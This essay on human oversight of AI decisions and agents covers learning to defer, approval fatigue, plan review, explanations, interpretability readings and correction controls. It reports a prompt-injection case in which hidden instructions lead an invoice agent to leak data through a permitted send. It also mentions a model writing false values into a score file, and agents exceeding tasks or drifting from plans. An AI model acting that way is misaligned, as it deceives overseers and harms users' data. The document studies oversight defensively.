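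Some claims should go to a person regardless of the formula's result. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) lists large impact and low confidence among the reasons to involve someone, and the formula covers both. It also lists unfamiliar cases, where the estimated chance of error is unreliable, and legal requirements, which apply whatever the estimate. The system must then find the right person and specify whether they should approve the proposal, correct it or just monitor the result. The choice of person also affects the formula, because a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant law won't catch as many as 75% of the errors that depend on it.

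### Learning to defer

The escalation rule above uses one catch rate for every claim, but reviewers catch errors in some claims more often than in others. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training a model to account for these differences, which they called "learning to defer". Earlier methods let a model hand a reviewer any case in which its confidence was low, which makes sense only if the reviewer is about equally good at all cases.

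Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty instead of sending these cases to the doctor.

In its simplest form, the rule is to defer case x to the reviewer when:

P(reviewer is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

The benefits office might have three claims like these:

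| Claim | Model is right | Reviewer is right | If the model defers whenever it is below 80% | If it learns to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign pension | 60% | 50% | Reviewer decides | Model decides |
| Self-employed income | 70% | 90% | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
| Couple separated but sharing a home | 88% | 97% | Model decides | Reviewer decides |

If the office chooses claims for review only by the model's confidence, it sends the first claim to someone who is more likely to get it wrong and keeps the third from someone who would probably get it right. The office should also find a caseworker who understands foreign pensions.

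*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a model to defer to an expert, using cases that have both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The model gets one extra possible answer, "defer". Training always raises the score of the correct answer, but raises the score of "defer" only if the expert was right. On a new case, the model defers if "defer" scores at least as high as every other answer.

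The simple rule doesn't account for reviewers' time, so it might defer 400 claims to people who can review 180. The office could then rank claims by how much more likely the reviewer is to be right than the software. The self-employed claimant, with a gap of 20 percentage points, would come before the separated couple, with a gap of nine. Raghu and colleagues rank cases in much the same way and stress that this requires estimates of both human and machine error for each case. Offices usually know less about their reviewers' errors than about their software's.

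Deferral can also affect fairness. Madras and colleagues suggest that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should defer that group's cases to the doctor less often. This could produce fairer decisions, but in a benefits office, claimants from that group would be less likely to have a person consider their case because the office had found that its staff were biased against them. It would be better to retrain or replace those staff.

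A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that most methods assume it stays constant. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The proposed method uses the reviewer's recent record to decide whether to defer the next case to them. It did better than standard methods on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech.

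However, the experts in those tests were simulated, although some simulations followed the accuracy of real annotators over time. The method can also measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it defers to that reviewer. If it stops sending claims to a tired reviewer, it gets no new results that would show she has recovered.

### Confident mistakes and random samples

All these rules rely on the software's estimate of its own chance of error. The estimates are "calibrated" if they match actual error rates, so that about 5% of the claims given a 5% chance of error are wrong. Dollar thresholds need calibrated estimates, but a ranking needs only the right order, so it still works if the software understates every risk by half.

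Neither method works if the software is confidently wrong about one kind of claim, a problem that active learning also has. Suppose it estimates a 3% chance of error for refusals based on a misread income record, when the true figure is 60%. At $400 of harm per error, reviewing one of these claims would prevent $180 of harm on average, but the estimate is below the 4% threshold and could be too low to place the claim among the 180 riskiest. Learning to defer has the same weakness, because the model will keep these claims if it wrongly predicts that it will do better than the reviewer. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) had this problem with coding agents. One said that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10% of the time but always sounded confident, so he couldn't tell when it was wrong.

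The office won't discover these mistakes by reviewing only the claims its software flags as risky. As *To Defer or Not to Defer?* notes, feedback arrives only after someone completes a review. Appeals provide some information about unreviewed claims, but many people wrongly refused never appeal, and people wrongly paid have no reason to.

The office therefore needs to review some claims at random, even though this catches few errors. Suppose it uses 20 of its 180 daily reviews on claims drawn at random from the 840 outside its top 160, and the proposals for seven of those 840 are wrong. The sample will contain a wrong proposal about once every six working days, and the reviewers will catch about one every eight days. If a new fault makes 42 of the 840 proposals wrong, the sample will contain about one a day, and the reviewers will catch about three every four days. A supervisor should notice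 the change within a couple of weeks.

This lowers the number of errors the office catches by a little over half an error a day, assuming that the 20 riskier claims it no longer reviews contain one error. That seems a small loss in exchange for finding out whether the ranking still works. The sample has to be random, however, because if reviewers can swap a long file for a short one, the office will learn mostly about short files. The office also has to know how many errors its reviewers miss, since a sample with few corrections may only mean that they weren't paying attention.

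### What happens when people approve every command

AI agents make review harder because one task can involve hundreds of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and attributes this to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Developers would have to show users a dangerous command to find out whether they would notice it.

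Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated check on the same commands.

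| Who stopped the command | Number of commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| The automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| At least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers added very little to the automated check. It missed 116 commands, and they caught six of them, about 5%. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. They seem to have noticed mostly the same dangers as the software. A second check is most useful when it catches mistakes the first one misses, so an organisation can't estimate the value of its reviewers from their catch rate alone.

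Testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but the drop may also occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the study to justify a new default with fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger among routine requests, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to engineers working on systems they know well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure,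 the systems that a live service runs on.

Outside the test, many users had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. Anthropic found that 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. It's easy to see why someone who faces hundreds of prompts would turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of them among the 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to their files. Reports of failures alone can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

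Frequent approval, like a falling correction rate, is weak evidence that an agent needs less review. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, those actions may be safe to automate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Anthropic's test supports the warning, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands too.

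It seems unfair to hold users fully responsible for whatever they approve. If a company knows that people miss most dangerous commands after 50 approval prompts, it can't reasonably treat later approvals as informed consent.

### What a single action leaves out

Even an alert reviewer can't always judge an action from the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the individual invoice rows into a file. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, and the request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

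The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
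| The action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People made much better decisions when they could see the original instruction and the agent's history. The evidence for also showing them a statement of the combined effect is weaker. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

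Volunteers who saw only a short description still stopped 45% of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. But the tasks were different, and the volunteers had only 12 decisions to make and saw an unsafe request half the time, while real users rarely see one. At the median speeds, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest screen. Because better prompts take longer to review, it becomes more important to choose which actions need one.

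### Approving plans

A user can approve an agent's plan before the agent starts work, instead of approving each command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, perhaps because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do and they see it before anyone has put much effort into the work.

The 39% may include safe plans that people rejected because they preferred another design or had thought of something to add, so it isn't a catch rate. Neither percentage measures how many dangerous plans or commands people missed, and Anthropic's experiment tested only commands.

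Reviewing a plan lets people change the goal, choose between approaches and rule things out, which they can't do by approving commands. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrated their supervision on the plan so that they would have less to do later. One developer wrote a "change contract" that listed the files an agent could change, how the result should behave and what the agent must not touch. A benefits office could similarly restrict an agent that updates claimants' addresses to changing only the address field.

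The main weakness of reviewing an agent's plan is that the agent may not follow it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents work. When they reviewed the work later, several relied heavily on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, which was much quicker than reading the code. However, a developer interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* described agents as "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also found that agents did more than asked while staying within their permissions. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one company. The 17 mostly delegated small tasks, so the risk may be greater on longer ones.

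The invoice agent would have passed both kinds of review, because its plan to reconcile the invoices and send the totals was sensible and its final request looked harmless. A reviewer could have found the problem only by comparing the request with the instruction and what the agent had put in the file. Approving a plan is therefore a reason to ask fewer questions during the work, but not to stop checking the work.

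*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines how often users should check an agent's work. Eric Horvitz earlier used expected utility, as the escalation rule does, to decide when software should offer help with a single task. Long tasks are different because an early mistake can spoil later steps. Suppose an agent has an independent 5% chance of making an error at each of 20 steps. If the user checks only at the end, there is a 64% chance that something has gone wrong, and a mistake at step 3 may ruin the next 17. If she checks after every five steps, each block has a 23% chance of containing an error, but she never has to redo more than five steps at a time.

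Their model places checks to minimise the expected time spent checking, finding mistakes, correcting them and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people, it reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. Better agents should need fewer checks, since each step is less likely to fail.

When a mistake can't be undone, preventing it matters more than saving time. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file at step 4, a check at step 5 comes too late. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is reversible, so people don't have to treat every action of the same type as equally risky. Mitchell and colleagues also propose limiting what an agent may do without approval, and using batch review, where the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together.

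The benefits office could combine these methods for the 200 address changes. A caseworker would approve the plan and its limits, then review the finished changes as a batch before they took effect. The agent would need separate approval before posting any letters, because the office can't take them back. Three decisions worth thinking about would replace 200 quick clicks. The list of changes should come from the software that records them, because the agent's summary might leave out an important one.

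## Showing the reviewer how an output was produced

A reviewer has to judge a claim from what is on her screen. The reviewer who refused the family in the benefits office saw only the proposal. The developer could add the income record, so that she could check whether the refusal was right. The developer could also use interpretability to show her how the software arrived at the refusal. This information helps her catch errors only if it looks different when the proposal is wrong. A clear account of how the software used an income of $2,400 a month won't show her that the software got that figure by misreading the record.

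### Sources and records of actions

The most direct way to help a reviewer is to show them the material that the software used. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to each judge eight factual claims with the help of an AI system's verdict. For every claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents it was based on without leaving the screen.

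Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants reported relying on this evidence in 68% of decisions, more than on anything else. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. Having the evidence on the same screen probably explains part of the difference, but participants also had no task other than judging claims.

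Sources can mislead people who judge them by appearance. The documents in this experiment didn't name their publishers, and some participants took statistics as a sign of reliability. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users treated citations, or just a fluent style, as evidence of accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, but cautions that junk sources and broken links presumably wouldn't have the same effect.

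An AI agent's equivalent of a source is a record of its actions. In the invoice experiment, volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see a log of earlier steps. Logs of real work are much harder to use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, they can include plans, tool choices and exchanges between components, and they grow faster than a person can read. An agent may also invent a tool that doesn't exist or misreport what a real one returned. So the reviewer needs to see the tool's actual output beside the agent's account of it, at least for the steps that matter most.

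### Confidence scores

Reviewers can easily misread a percentage. One screen in Warren and colleagues' experiment gave the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. The researchers calculated certainty from the entropy of the model's verdict, a measure of spread that active learning can also use. If a certainty score is 1 minus the entropy in bits, a model that gives "False" a probability of about 82% gets a score of about 31%. A reviewer who took 31% as the probability that the claim was false could wrongly conclude that "True" was the better verdict.

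Participants followed the AI's advice 62.6% of the time when its certainty score was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels. The score therefore influenced participants without helping them judge which verdicts to accept. Participants had no way of knowing this, which is why an office should test a score before displaying it.

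Even if confidence scores are calibrated, about ten of every 100 claims scored at 90% will be wrong, and the scores don't show which ten. This may explain why, in a 2020 study described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability without making their decisions more accurate. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which information about a model's uncertainty did improve decisions. Scores seem most useful to a reviewer who has information the software lacks and can concentrate on the doubtful cases.

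### Entropy as a warning of invented content

Language models sometimes invent facts and state them as confidently as real ones. The August 2026 proposal to make human involvement a design objective suggests showing users a model's entropy as a warning. One way to measure it is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

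Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the benefits office asks a model ten times when a claimant's last job ended:

| The ten answers | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| All give 14 March | 0 |
| Eight give 14 March, two give 14 May | 0.72 |
| Four different dates, given four, three, two and one times | 1.85 |
| Ten different dates | 3.32 |

When asked the same question several times, a model that has found the date in the file will usually repeat it, while one that is filling a gap with a plausible date may give a different date each time. High entropy across the answers is therefore a good reason to open the file. Grouping the answers by meaning is important because five answers of "14 March" and five of "the fourteenth of March" would otherwise have one bit of entropy, even though they all agree.

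Entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. If the income record gives a quarterly figure and the model reads it as monthly every time, all ten answers will be the same and wrong. The entropy will be zero, just as it is for a correct date, and asking another hundred times won't help. Active learning and risk rankings miss confident mistakes for the same reason. Entropy also raises false alarms when a question has many good answers, such as how to begin a letter. The proposal lists the reliability of entropy as an open question.

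People can also respond to disagreement that isn't expressed as a number. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. An office could show reviewers two conflicting answers side by side, so they could see both that something needed checking and what to check.

### Feature attributions and named concepts

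A feature attribution divides an output among the inputs that contributed to it. Suppose the software gives the average claim a 20% chance of refusal and the claim under review 75%. SHAP, a widely used method, might break the 55-percentage-point difference into 40 points added by income, 20 added by savings and five subtracted by household size.

Attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to a score, can expose a bad reason. If 30 points came from the claimant's postcode, the reviewer should object. But if the software refused a family's claim because it misread their income, the attribution would show income as the main reason, as it would for a correct refusal. The reviewer cannot tell from the attribution whether the income figure is right, because it only describes how the software used that figure.

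The evidence for attributions is mostly discouraging. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which explanations based on features or rules often improved people's decisions no more than the AI's prediction alone. They also cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations helped, so the effect may depend on the task. In a 2025 study, a language model turned SHAP results into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning better, but the narratives did not affect whether their decisions agreed with the AI's.

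Developers can also build a concept bottleneck model, which must base its output on concepts that people have named. It might first estimate whether a claimant lives alone, has savings below the limit and income above it, then calculate its proposal from those estimates alone. The reviewer can compare each estimate with the file, which is easier than interpreting a list of percentage points.

The concept names can still mislead the reviewer. A model might estimate "lives alone" at 0.7 for some claimants and 0.9 for others, with the difference encoding information unrelated to living alone. A screen that shows "yes" in both cases would hide this. The list of concepts may also omit something important about the claimant.

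### Written chains of thought

Many language models write out a series of steps before they answer. This chain of thought, or reasoning trace, can make an error easy to find. For example, if the trace includes "monthly income: $2,400" but the applicant's record shows that amount per quarter, the reviewer can stop a mistaken refusal.

Treating a reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its answer is riskier. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that traces don't always reflect what determined a model's answer, and that a correct trace is only loosely associated with a correct answer. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of the traces, which puts the reader another step away from the computation. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' chains of thought had become less useful for monitoring. A reviewer can reasonably treat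 a trace as a list of claims to check, but the absence of suspicious steps is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Readings of a model's internal states

Some researchers try to read a model's computation directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a model's internal state into words the model is disposed to produce, immediately or later.

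A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in that state affected the final state, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final state)/∂(state at this layer)

Multiplying a new state by J estimates its effect on the final state. The model's output step can convert that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words make up the reading. Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to use a word from the word's role in one particular text.

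For example, the researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the reading, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives examples closer to a reviewer's work. "ERROR" appeared while a model read code with a bug that nobody had mentioned. "Injection" and "fake" appeared when a model read search results containing hidden malicious instructions. "Manipulation" appeared as a model typed false values into a score file to make its results look better.

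Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these representations affect what a model reports. They asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its internal representation of that item for that of another item, separately testing the part that the J-lens can express and the rest. Swapping the J-lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest, even though the J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. This is good evidence that the J-lens picks up something the model uses when it reports.

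But models can use information that doesn't pass through the part the J-lens reads. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" there, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Well-practised processing seems to bypass this part. A routine misreading of income records might bypass it too, and then the J-lens would not show the error.

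Another limit is that each reading consists of separate words, so "income", "month" and "wrong" might appear together without showing how they are related. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and they don't claim that monitoring the readings is enough to catch misbehaviour. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose parameters are public.

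The paper's main experiments measure what models do, so they don't show whether such readings would help ordinary reviewers. A reviewer who sees "fake" might catch a forged document, but she might also trust a bad proposal because no alarming word appeared. The benefits office should test this by giving the readings to only some of its reviewers and comparing how many known errors each group catches.

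Choosing which cases people review may be a more promising early use, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest. Suppose a set of warning words appeared for 80% of the office's wrong proposals and 10% of its sound ones. Checking for those words would flag 24 wrong proposals and 97 sound ones a day, and the reviewers could examine all 121 carefully. These rates are invented, but an office could measure the real ones without asking reviewers to interpret the words.

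### Explanations that people can't check

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. This can improve decisions overall if the AI is better than the people, but it also means that reviewers, whose job is to stop errors, miss more of them.

Palod and colleagues looked for the same effect with language models. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which few could solve themselves. Each of five groups had 25 people. Everyone judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw some form of explanation:

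| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they helped people tell the two apart. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. These figures are weak support for the study's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right.

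People who read a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Showing people arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points compared with no explanation. The difference is about seven judgments out of 100 in each group, and the paper's main text reports no test of whether it could be due to chance, so the idea deserves a larger trial.

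Half of the answers in this study were wrong, whereas only 3% of proposals in the benefits office are. If the office's reviewers behaved like the participants, those shown arguments for and against would reject about two more of the 30 wrong proposals a day than those shown traces, but also about 71 more of the 970 sound ones. Reviewers would probably behave differently if they knew that errors were rare, but a method that ties for best when half the answers are wrong could still be a poor choice for an office where few are.

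Marusich and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three-quarters of them also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

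The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations had no clear effect on how often people followed it, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. A later, exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive styles, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

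It makes sense that these explanations didn't help, because they gave participants nothing new to check. They drew on facts that participants could already see, and nobody can look up in advance whether a student will pass. The explanations could still change how people felt about a prediction.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment could check the AI's advice, and they did much better, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison with the exam problems. They used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones, a difference of almost 38 points. Every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of that difference came from having access to it.

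The experiment showed some people reasons for the AI's verdict, others reasons for its uncertainty, and a third group only the verdict and the certainty score. This made no significant difference to how often they used correct or incorrect advice. The main effect was on how much they read. People without a written explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups). An explanation can therefore save time, but partly because people check less.

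*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a Stanford analysis that helps explain the mixed results. The analysis found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a real incentive to look for errors.

The first condition is hard to meet in the benefits office. Suppose finding a mistake in a file takes eight minutes. An explanation that highlights the relevant line might reduce this to 30 seconds, which fits within the 86 seconds the reviewer has for each claim. A page of reasoning that she must compare with the whole file would make the job longer, so she would probably skip the comparison. The second condition depends on management. If the office counts only how many claims she settles, she may not read even the highlighted line.

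### Verifiable and persuasive explanations

An explanation makes an answer verifiable if a mistake in the answer is likely to show up as something the reviewer can see is wrong. It is merely persuasive if it would sound equally good either way. The benefits software could explain its refusal in two styles:

- **Persuasive:** "A full review of the claimant's financial circumstances shows that their income is too high for support."
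- **Verifiable:** "Income: $2,400 a month. Limit: $2,000. Source: income record, line 12", with line 12 displayed underneath.

If line 12 gives $2,400 as a quarterly figure, the reviewer can catch the mistake in seconds from the second explanation. The first explanation doesn't help, because it would read the same if the income really were too high.

Asking reviewers which style of explanation they find helpful is a bad way to choose one. In Palod and colleagues' study, people rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning traces 56.5%. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A feeling of understanding seems to have made them less critical. Palod and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw a single explanation trusted an unfaithful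 one as much as a genuine one.

Every statement in a verifiable explanation can be true while the explanation leaves out important evidence, such as a letter showing that the claimant lost their job last month. Checking the lines it cites won't reveal the omission. The screen should therefore also list any documents the software didn't use, and perhaps give the best argument against the software's proposal. That argument would be most useful if it pointed to something in the file, so that the reviewer could check it instead of choosing between two well-written paragraphs.

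### Understanding enough to answer for a decision

Under the August 2026 proposal, interpretability would help people reach the complete understanding that responsibility supposedly requires. None of the methods above gives a reviewer complete understanding, but she can make most decisions without it, just as doctors prescribed aspirin before they knew how it worked.

To answer for a refusal, the reviewer needs to know which facts it depends on, which rule connects them to the outcome, and where she can check both. She should also know the software's common mistakes, such as confusing quarterly and monthly income. If she has that knowledge and enough time, it is fair to blame her for missing a figure in front of her, but not for a fault that would show up only in the model's internal states.

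Unlike the reviewer, the developer has to find out why the software confuses the two kinds of income and whether the same fault affects other records. Attributions and internal readings may be more useful for this work, because engineers can compare thousands of cases and test their interpretations. If they find a fault, they should give reviewers something they can use, such as a warning on every claim with quarterly income.

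Reviewers cannot verify some outputs. If the office used software to predict which claimants would find work within six months, no document in the file could show whether a prediction was right. The reviewer could check that the software had the correct facts, but otherwise she could rely only on its record in similar cases. Responsibility for acting on such predictions belongs mainly to the managers who decided that the record was good enough.

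## Letting people correct, redirect and stop the system

Suppose a reviewer notices that the software has read a family's quarterly income as monthly. If the resulting refusal is still a draft, she can reject it. If the letter has gone out, she has to undo the decision. If an agent is halfway through recalculating 200 claims with the same mistake, she has to redirect it. None of this keeps the software from misreading other quarterly records, so someone also has to change how it reads them, and she may want to stop the software until they do.

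Each of these controls depends on something that the developer has to build beforehand:

| Control | What has to exist already | How long the person has |
|---|---|---|
| Reject or edit one output | Drafts that take effect only after approval | As long as the draft can wait |
| Undo an action | A copy of the earlier state and a log of what followed | Until other people rely on the result |
| Redirect a task | Saved checkpoints and limited permissions | Until the next irreversible step |
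| Change the rule or knowledge | Rules that staff can edit, test and restore | Days, though errors continue in the meantime |
| Stop the system | A safe stopping state and another way to do the work | Often minutes or seconds |

### Editing and undoing

A reviewer who can only approve or reject a benefits decision has to redo the whole decision when one figure, such as the family's income, is wrong. It's better to let her correct the figure and have the software recalculate the award and rewrite the letter. If the software recalculates only the award, the family could receive a payment along with a letter explaining why they don't qualify.

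The time people have to correct a system varies a lot. Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, imagine a designer who points at a button and asks for a different size. The system shows that it plans to scale the button to 150%, and that it relied on her words, gesture and gaze. She can accept the plan, change the figure or refuse. In a second scenario, a warehouse worker tells a robot to "stop there", then changes its planned stopping distance from 1.5 metres to one metre. The designer has time to think and can reverse a bad change later, but the worker has only moments. Bhatt and Mayer acknowledge that an explanation might distract the worker or arrive too late to help. They haven't built the system or tested it with users.

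In both scenarios, the system would also learn from the correction. This could turn a decision about one case into a general rule without anyone intending it. The worker may have wanted the robot to stop at one metre only because something was blocking the aisle. The system should ask the person whether each correction applies only to that case or to all similar ones.

Restoring a changed record is easier than reversing the effects of the change. Suppose an agent enters the wrong address for a claimant, posts a letter there and closes the claim when nobody replies. Restoring the old address doesn't reopen the claim. The software has to log which later actions depended on the address, so that a caseworker can reverse those too.

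The office cannot take back a letter once the claimant has read it, but it can allow time for corrections before sending it. It could hold refusals for a day and send payments immediately, since it considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment. The delay helps only if somebody uses the day to look for errors.

### Redirecting a task

If the reviewer intervenes after the agent has recalculated 80 of the 200 claims, the agent has to change how it handles claims from 81 onward and go back over the first 80. Otherwise, the office will have decided similar claims differently. The reviewer should be able to pause the agent before writing the new instruction, because a fast agent could finish another 30 claims while she types.

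Limited permissions reduce the harm when a person redirects the agent late. If the agent can only prepare drafts, its first 80 mistakes haven't reached anyone. The agent may also accept a new instruction and later return to its old approach, just as agents sometimes drift from an approved plan. The reviewer should therefore inspect a few claims soon after the change and a few more near the end.

### Editing the knowledge behind an answer

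The customer-support chatbot that Suksakul and colleagues studied shows the difference between correcting an answer and governing a system. Its first version answered from the company's manuals. Suppose a manual told customers to reinstall a program when staff knew restarting it was enough. If a staff member corrected the chatbot's reply to one customer, the next customer would still be told to reinstall.

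The engineers rebuilt the chatbot as six components, which route each message, match it to stored topics, resolve ambiguous requests, extract the details needed to solve the problem, select a human-written procedure, and format the reply. Support staff can update topics through the web interface, set constraints on the details the chatbot collects, and track the subjects it doesn't cover.

With separate components, staff can often fix the cause of a bad reply. If the chatbot confuses two topics, they can edit the topics. If it gives instructions for the wrong version of a product, they can require it to find out the version first. With the original design, they would have had to rewrite the manuals or ask an engineer for help.

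Engineers still choose the models and decide how the components fit together, so staff govern only part of the system. Staff edits can also do more damage than a single bad reply, because a wrong procedure affects every customer with that problem. An organisation should test edits on past questions, record who made them and keep the previous version. The engineers tracked how accurately the chatbot classified questions and linked this to whether it followed procedures and resolved problems. However, Suksakul and colleagues don't report results for the old and new versions, so it's unclear how much the redesign improved the answers.

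Cheng and Cheng propose something similar for the rules about when an agent must ask a person. They would keep these rules in a separate service instead of writing them into each application. The benefits office could then tighten a rule for all its agents at once, but one careless edit could also weaken every agent's safeguards.

### Correcting a concept inside a model

Staff can edit the chatbot's procedures because they are ordinary text. Much of what a model learns is spread across numbers that are harder to edit. A concept bottleneck model bases its output on concepts that people have named, so users can change the values of those concepts. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a model wrongly detects dots on unmarked skin. A user sets "dots" to zero, and the model predicts again without them.

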